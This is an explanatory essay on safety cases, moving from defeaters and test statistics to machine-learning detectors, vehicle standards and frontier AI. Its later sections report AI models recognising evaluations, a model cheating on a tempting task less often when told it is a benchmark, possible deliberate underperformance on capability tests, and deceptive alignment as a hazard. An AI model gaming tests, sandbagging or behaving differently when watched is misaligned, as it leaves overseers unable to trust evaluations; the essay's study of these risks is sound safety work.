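In the SEI method, confidence grows as the team removes doubts. If it has dealt with the first two defeaters but not the third, its confidence is 2 out of 3, written 2|3, which is not a probability of 67%. The count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out doubts nobody has thought of, and a team can improve its score by adding doubts that are easy to remove. The list of remaining doubts is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the score.

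Version 3 of the GSN standard also lets users show doubts in a diagram. It added a "challenges" relationship, which links a counter-argument to the part of the case it disputes, and a way to mark an element as defeated. On a diagram of the Nimrod case, an engineer could have attached "crews use this duct throughout the flight" to the claim that fire was unlikely, but someone would still have had to ask a crew about the duct. Language models may help to find weaknesses. In a 2025 trial, several models, all now superseded, reviewed GSN arguments fairly well, though people still had to refine the results.

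Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a higher standard in Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. Each step of the argument should be deductive where possible, meaning that a claim must be true if the claims supporting it are true. The people writing the safety case must also search for defeaters until they can justify believing that no credible new information would change their conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this property indefeasibility, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. The writers record any doubt they can't remove as a residual risk and explain why it is acceptable.

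Nobody can prove that they have thought of every doubt, so indefeasibility remains a matter of judgement. But a reviewer who applies this standard can reject a case by producing one credible doubt that it doesn't address. The untested low battery would be enough to reject the pump's case.

### How many tests are enough?

The pump argument lacks the statistics to support its claim. If the cut-off failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, its chance of working on all of n independent demands would be 0.999ⁿ. This first falls below 1% at n = 4,603, so the team needs 4,603 failure-free demands to support the claim at 99% confidence.

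The 5,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough, with confidence of about 99.3%. A single failure would have reduced this to about 96%, and the team would have needed roughly 6,600 tests in total, with no second failure, to get back to 99%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is why testing alone rarely supports claims of very low failure rates.

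The calculation assumes the demands are independent and representative of home use. Running the same 50 simulated faults 100 times each would produce 5,000 results but much less evidence than 5,000 independent demands.

Here, 99% confidence means that a cut-off with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 1% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the claim has a 99% probability of being true. To get that probability, an engineer needs Bayesian statistics, which combines the test results with a prior belief. An engineer who starts by considering every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely becomes 99% sure after 4,602 demands without a failure, almost the same number as before. One with good grounds for trusting the design would need fewer, but a reviewer might not share that trust.

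### What leftover doubt does to a claim

Researchers at City University London, including Bloomfield, worked out how much a remaining doubt could matter. Let y be the claimed probability of failure on demand and x the probability that this claim is wrong. In the worst case, the cut-off always fails if the claim is wrong, and fails with probability y if it is right. The overall chance of failure is then:

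x + (1 − x)y = x + y − xy

For the pump, y is 0.001. If the team is 99% sure of that figure, x is 0.01 and the result is 0.01099, or about 1 failure in 91 demands. With one demand per 100 years of use, the guarantee falls from one unstopped over-infusion in 100,000 years to one in about 9,100 years. To guarantee at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands overall, the team could show that the cut-off fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands and be 99.95% sure of it.

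This bound is deliberately pessimistic. A cut-off that has just passed 5,000 tests almost certainly doesn't fail every time, so the team can use the results to argue for a smaller penalty, unless its doubt is about the test rig itself. The bound is most useful as a warning that reducing the claimed failure rate achieves little when x is much larger than y.

Doubts also add up across a case. Suppose the top claim depends on ten subclaims, each with a 95% probability of being true. Each then has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these chances don't overlap and add up to 50%, so the probability that all ten subclaims are true could be as low as 50%. If the subclaims are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To guarantee 95% for the whole set, the team would need 99.5% for each subclaim. A reviewer who finds every branch "fairly convincing" may therefore still have good reason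 to reject the case.

### Formulas for overall confidence

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the top claim from scores for each part of the argument. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined twelve such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Proponents had usually offered a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but no controlled experiment or historical study. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got implausible answers from every technique.

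A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose a case covers ten hazards, and the reviewer gives nine of them a confidence of 0.99 and the tenth zero, because nobody has analysed it. The average is 0.89, which looks acceptable even though the tenth hazard may be the one that kills people. Hazard H73 on the Nimrod was such a hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 work on Assurance 2.0, answer this by judging the argument before calculating anything. A case with an unsupported claim or an unresolved defeater fails at that stage, so a good average can't make up for the flaw. They use probabilities only to weigh the evidence and compare the strength of arguments that have already passed. This deals with the missing hazard if reviewers notice the omission. It doesn't show that the remaining numbers are accurate, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation still applies.

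### Do safety cases reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases do what they are meant to do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, raise this problem in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). They think researchers should establish which needs safety cases are supposed to meet, explain how the practice meets them, and then measure whether it does so at reasonable cost. They reviewed existing work on all three questions and concluded that the field needs better answers.

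NASA funded one of the fuller attempts to collect the evidence, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Most of the evidence was experience and expert opinion, which can explain how a safety case might prevent an accident but can't show how many accidents safety cases have prevented. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about how safety experts saw the benefits and challenges.

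Major accidents are too rare for easy comparisons, and the Nimrod reforms, like the offshore reforms after Piper Alpha, changed much besides safety cases. In *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, a statement for the accident's 20th anniversary, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, the NAD Group, credits the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety but gives no accident figures. A more practical test would be to plant known hazards in a design, give it to teams working with and without a safety case, and count how many each team finds.

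## Safety cases for machine learning and frontier AI

An engineer can check the insulin pump's cut-off against a written rule that the motor must stop when the dose goes over the limit, but nobody can write such a rule for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Developers instead train a model on labelled examples, and its behaviour comes from the data. A tester can show that the model gets particular images right, but has no complete specification to verify it against. Classical safety cases assume precise specifications, predictable components and hazards that analysts can list in advance, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

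The system and its surroundings also keep changing. Electric scooters may appear on the roads where a self-driving car operates, or the manufacturer may retrain the car's model. A company that builds on another firm's language model may receive an update it didn't ask for, and so be unable to keep using the version it assessed.

### A pedestrian detector in six stages

These problems are manageable when the system has one task in a defined environment. The University of York's method for such systems is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021. It starts from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and has six stages. Here is how they might go for an invented detector that triggers a car's emergency brakes:

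1. **Scoping.** The team records the detector's role, its environment and the safety requirement it inherits from the car. Suppose the car drives at up to 50 km/h in daylight and must stop for anyone in its path. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates this into requirements on the model. If the model looks for people from 30 metres away, the car has about two-thirds of a second to spare, or six frames from a camera that takes ten a second. The model must therefore recognise every pedestrian in at least one of those six frames, whatever their height, clothing or posture.
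3. **Data.** The team specifies what the images must contain and checks them for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A collection with no wheelchair users would be incomplete. Some images go into a separate set for verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the model, test it on their own test set and record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against the requirements, using images that the developers haven't seen.
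6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car and test it with the real camera and brakes. They also have to show that the car copes when the model makes a mistake or conditions fall outside the scope, such as nightfall.

Each stage produces evidence and a fragment of argument, which the team joins to the safety case for the whole car.

A weak safety argument can look strongest at the verification stage. Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. Misses in successive frames are likely to be correlated, because the frames show the same person in the same light. Treating them as independent would imply that the model misses the same person six times in a row only once in a million approaches. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the model can't recognise at all, perhaps because they are pushing a loaded bicycle, the true rate is at least 1 in 1,000. A reviewer should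 therefore ask for results by pedestrian, not by frame, with unusual pedestrians reported separately.

### What the vehicle standards add

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic parts malfunction, such as when a camera freezes on one frame. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The manufacturer has to compile a safety case, but the standard doesn't cover a model that runs exactly as built and still fails to detect a person.

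ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the design isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under SOTIF, engineers search for conditions that trigger such errors and try to leave fewer dangerous situations unidentified.

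Neither standard was written for a car without a human driver. UL 4600, which first appeared in 2020 and reached a third edition in 2023, covers fully autonomous vehicles and is built around the safety case. It contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no minimum road performance, so a manufacturer has to justify its own target. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

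UN vehicle regulators prepared a global regulation on automated driving for adoption in June 2026. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case and to have their safety management audited.

### Dynamic safety cases

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds on the road. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a similar approach in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). In a dynamic safety case, engineers identify the claims and assumptions most likely to go wrong, monitor relevant data, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and respond by changing the system or the case.

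Suppose the detector's safety case claims that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the fleet misses four in its first 10,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the chance of four or more misses would be about 2%. The manufacturer could decide in advance to reopen the argument if this happens, and whether the cars should keep driving in the meantime.

Missed detections are hard to count because a car can't log a pedestrian it never detected, so the manufacturer needs a second sensor or people to review recordings. A trigger also detects only the problems that someone thought to measure. Lee and colleagues want to link claims to live measurements in the same way for generative AI, where this limitation is worse because users keep finding new uses for a model.

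### The 2024 proposals for frontier AI

Two papers brought safety cases to frontier AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that developers should argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a defined period of deployment. They defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) has a wider scope. They think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count design, training and fine-tuning as development.

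Both papers supported the idea by citing its use in established industries. But a frontier model has no equivalent of the detector's 30-metre requirement. The model can write a poem or look for a flaw in a bank's software, and its developers learn how well it does each only after training it.

### The inability argument

The simplest argument for releasing such a model is that it can't do the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this argument to computer attacks and uses CAE to break down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

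The developer begins with risk models, which describe who might use the AI to do what. For example, a criminal with little training might use it to break into company servers. From each risk model, the developer derives proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the real attack, such as exploiting planted flaws in test programs. The developer then defines the test conditions and runs the tests. The table shows the claims this argument needs, with an example defeater for each.

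| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the serious ways to misuse the model | Threat analysis by security experts | Attackers combine the model with a tool that the experts didn't consider |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't provide serious help with the real attack | Comparison of the tasks with past attacks | A human attacker does the one step that the model fails |
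| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Record of the prompts, tools and fine-tuning they used | Someone finds a better method after release |
| The model fails the proxy tasks | Test results | There were too few tasks, or the model failed on purpose |

Most test results also don't justify saying that a model "can't" do something. If the model fails all 50 tasks in a test set, this shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate on such tasks is below about 5.8%. At a 5.8% success rate, an attacker who used the model against 50 similar servers would have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one.

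An inability argument can also stop being true as models improve, and for cyber attacks this has largely happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released by September. Anthropic relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests to Fable, and on vetting the people who use Mythos. For biological and chemical weapons, it still makes a narrower inability claim. It judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It holds this view "with some uncertainty" and kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

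### Models that suspect a test

The last defeater in the table used to be mostly theoretical. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. The findings accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December.

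A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and carry on as before, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. There is less evidence about how this awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points to Anthropic's audits, in which awareness of a test shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

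A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs without any added text, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather artificial task.

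A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for claims about what it will do than for claims about what it can do. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that behaviour may not carry over to real use. AISI raised this concern about earlier Anthropic models that made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. Recognising a test undermines an inability argument only if the model also hides its ability, which requires some motive to do badly. More tests of the same kind won't remove either doubt, so the developer needs different evidence, such as tests that the model can't tell from real work, or fine-tuning that would bring out a hidden skill.

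### What carries over from engineering

The sharpest criticism of the frontier AI proposals comes from the University of York, where GSN originated. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept that safety cases could help with frontier AI, but think AI researchers have adopted the name without most of the method. The argument for using safety cases was that they work in other industries, and it fails if AI researchers use none of those industries' techniques.

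Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. Clymer and colleagues, and much of the work since, focus on the decision to deploy a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer could similarly filter dangerous material out of the training data, or decide against an architecture whose reasoning people can't read. A case that begins after training can't influence those choices. The same mistake led to repeated redesigns at Sellafield.

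They also find the hazard analysis thin. They ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards because this would undo the flexibility of goal-based regulation. In the cyber template, they found a claim attached directly to evidence with no argument between them, although the template uses CAE (claims, arguments, evidence).

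Feakins and colleagues have a weaker objection to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They reply that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases after the Nimrod Review. But the Ministry was rejecting a new name for the safety case, so its decision isn't evidence about whether a second, opposing document would help.

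Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a GSN argument whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: the model giving people chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. Each branch has separate goals for development, deployment and post-deployment, with evidence under each.

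A sketch of the CBRN branch shows how a developer might work through the risk. The training data contain too much dangerous information to remove it all. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't always work. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named senior person has to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as the model flattering its users more.

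Unlike the cyber template, the example includes decisions about training in its argument. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it shows where evidence would go but doesn't show that any system is safe. It also doesn't resolve how to weigh human extinction, whose severity seems infinite, as Feakins and colleagues note. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it doesn't, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to avoiding an infinite harm. A developer would need something else, such as an agreed limit on the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has set one.

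Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make it harder for developers to reason well about risk. He would instead have companies collect evidence and report how much risk they think there is. His criticism resembles Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies only to the AI version. This response is only partly convincing, since the Nimrod case, which came from an established industry, was also "paper safety".

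Other researchers see the gaps as work still to do. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI published a list of open problems in 2025, including basic ones such as which notation to use and what the top claim should be. Lee and colleagues value safety cases partly as an "epistemic discipline", because stating a claim and a baseline forces people to be specific about risks they would otherwise discuss vaguely. This seems right, and a developer can benefit from it well before its case is complete. But people may treat an incomplete case as good enough, so it matters a lot whether gaps in the case can stop a project.

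### What developers do now

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, Anthropic's 2025 safety policy promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's current practice is closer to what Greenblatt recommended. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates a level of risk, but supports the estimate with eight numbered claims and their subclaims, much like a safety case. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

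METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment argument in October with much less access than a nuclear inspector would have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

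Google DeepMind included safety cases in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company monitors. Under the 2025 version, when a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, so the company's own people judge its safety case.

OpenAI has gone furthest in applying safety cases to training. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its next model might reach its highest threshold for cyber risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier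 AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines address several of the faults that critics have found in safety cases. According to the business journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. This is close to the risk case that Clymer and colleagues suggested. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan for pausing if a new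 discovery undermines the case. As written, this amounts to a dynamic safety case, though the guidelines don't use that term. OpenAI was still putting the measures into practice when it published them.

A dissent report is only useful if its author feels free to dissent. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are in a dispute with their former employer, but a reviewer of an OpenAI safety case would want to know whether their account is true.

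Outside pressure for firmer safety practices is growing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. In Britain, the House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists missing pre-release safety evidence among the country's gaps.
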